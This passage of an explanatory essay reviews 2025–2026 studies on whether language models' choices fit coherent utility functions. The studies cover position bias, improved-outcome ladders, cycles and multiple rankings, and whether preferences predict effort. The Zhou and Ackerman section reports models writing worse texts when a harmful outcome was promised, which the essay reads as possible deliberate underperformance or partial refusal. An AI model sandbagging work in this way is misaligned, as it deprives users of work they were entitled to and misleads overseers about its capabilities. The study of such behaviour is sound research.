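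Larger models also tended to act on the ranking when they could answer freely. One question was which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well short of always maximising it.

### Wording, order and small changes

Some models favour an answer because of its position. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was labelled A. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think the model always answers A when it is indifferent. They found that the utility function fitted much better when they treated such answers as an even split.

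This explanation is plausible, but the model might instead have a preferential gap, like the person who couldn't choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Three sums of money can't distinguish these possibilities, but adding a fourth sum, $3,500, might, since even a small improvement should end indifference.

The fitted utilities were fairly stable under other changes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors or placed them after long passages of computer code. But these tests changed only how the outcomes were presented.

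Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika's set and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For example, a ladder of this kind might run from a treatment that slightly relieves a disease to one that cures it. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

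| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped a lot, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are and that coherence doesn't simply increase with capability.

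The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that never chooses any version of an outcome passes. The failures still matter because a utility function fitted to the original outcomes may predict other choices between them but not what happens when one of them improves.

Another possibility is that a model's choices come from several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers worded the questions four ways and showed each pair in both orders.

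Their test relies on a rule that choices should follow if they come from a utility function with the same kind of noise for every item. For example, a model that chooses joke X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

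This doesn't quite refute the kind of function Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own variance. If Z's utility varies a lot, X might beat Y almost every time but beat Z only 84% of the time, even though Z has the lowest mean. But no choice of variances can produce a cycle in which each item beats the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of what looks like such a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

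They suggest that a model may switch between consistent rankings, much as a group of voters can produce a cycle even though no voter has circular preferences. In the moral dilemmas, they found the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one in Gemma 4 31B. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

It is less clear that each ranking is a set of values, because the method also found about 4.9 rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where the model was presumably guessing in different ways. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, it worked well for up to four rankings and less well for five, so the highest counts are the least certain.

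A related problem arises when people use language models to estimate somebody else's preferences. If a model judges that a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a rug, it should also judge that the customer would pay $10 to swap the rug for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, and their results suggest that no single utility function faithfully summarises such judgements. This is evidence about how models describe people's preferences, not about how models themselves choose between outcomes.

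### Whether choices predict actions

Nothing changes in the world when a model answers "A" to a question about world poverty. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han tried to get closer to real behaviour by comparing the principles that models state with their decisions in detailed scenarios. In one case, they asked a model whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled a trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that such a scenario is still hypothetical, since the model has no reason to think there is a trolley.

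In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and had to begin the one they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose between putting 10 or 20 words into alphabetical order, or between writing 2 or 4 metaphors. Models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, even when the amount of text was the same. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

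That is surprising if a system's preferences simply match what its training rewarded, because developers often reward models for tedious work. But Wang and colleagues couldn't test the models as they were before this stage of training, so they don't know where the tendency came from.

Wang and colleagues also found that models strongly preferred questions designed to prompt the kind of text models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred these to questions people had posted on Quora, a question-and-answer website. The researchers call this a preference for leisure. Other explanations are possible, since a language model helped write the leisure questions, and the models also preferred well-written questions in general.

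More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. In choices between professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in 13 models.

Wang and colleagues prefer the uncorrected figures because they regard cycles as incoherent whatever causes them. But if Mazeika and colleagues are right about indifference, a model that answers A whenever it is indifferent will produce cycles without having circular preferences. The uncorrected trend may then partly reflect how models of different ability answer when indifferent.

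In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. This replicates Mazeika's basic result.

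The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing what the prompt had promised. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting text |
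|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility didn't raise it. The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, so the tasks weren't too easy, or the judges too insensitive, to show a difference. By Levin's criterion, asking for more effort is a good tool for influencing these models, but offering a preferred reward is not.

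The models wrote worse texts when the sponsor promised something harmful, so the promise had some effect even if they didn't believe in the sponsor. This also complicates the conclusion that preferences don't motivate the models, because someone who wanted to prevent harm might deliberately write a losing essay. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may instead have been partly refusing the task. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The fitted utilities therefore seem to predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others.

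### What a good fit shows

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the most capable models in these experiments. Ajayi and colleagues tested the GPT-5.4 family on their ladders. Zhou and Ackerman used models such as GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, and left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. Chawla and colleagues tested only open-weight models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. None of these experiments covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in September 2026.

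The representation claim holds fairly well for the tested models within certain sets of choices. It could have failed, since the function scores only the outcomes on offer and has to predict new comparisons between them. For some models and questions, it does fail or needs several functions. A good fit in one set of choices doesn't guarantee a good fit when the outcomes improve slightly or the model has to do some work.

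The same experiments are evidence against the identity claim. Seven models wrote essays and translated Chinese into English, and their fitted utilities for saving lives don't explain how they did it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. But when Wang and colleagues gave models free time and a set of tools, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models with similar utilities can evidently do very different things.

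Researchers can also change a model's utilities without replacing the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They didn't find a separate component to replace and had to adjust the network itself, which partly supports the critic who said that a network's utility function would be entangled with everything else. But they also penalised changes in how the model processed ordinary text, and report that this preserved its performance. It is more natural to say that the same model now makes different choices, with most of its knowledge and skills intact, than to say that the training replaced one mind with another, as it would have if a mind were its utility function.
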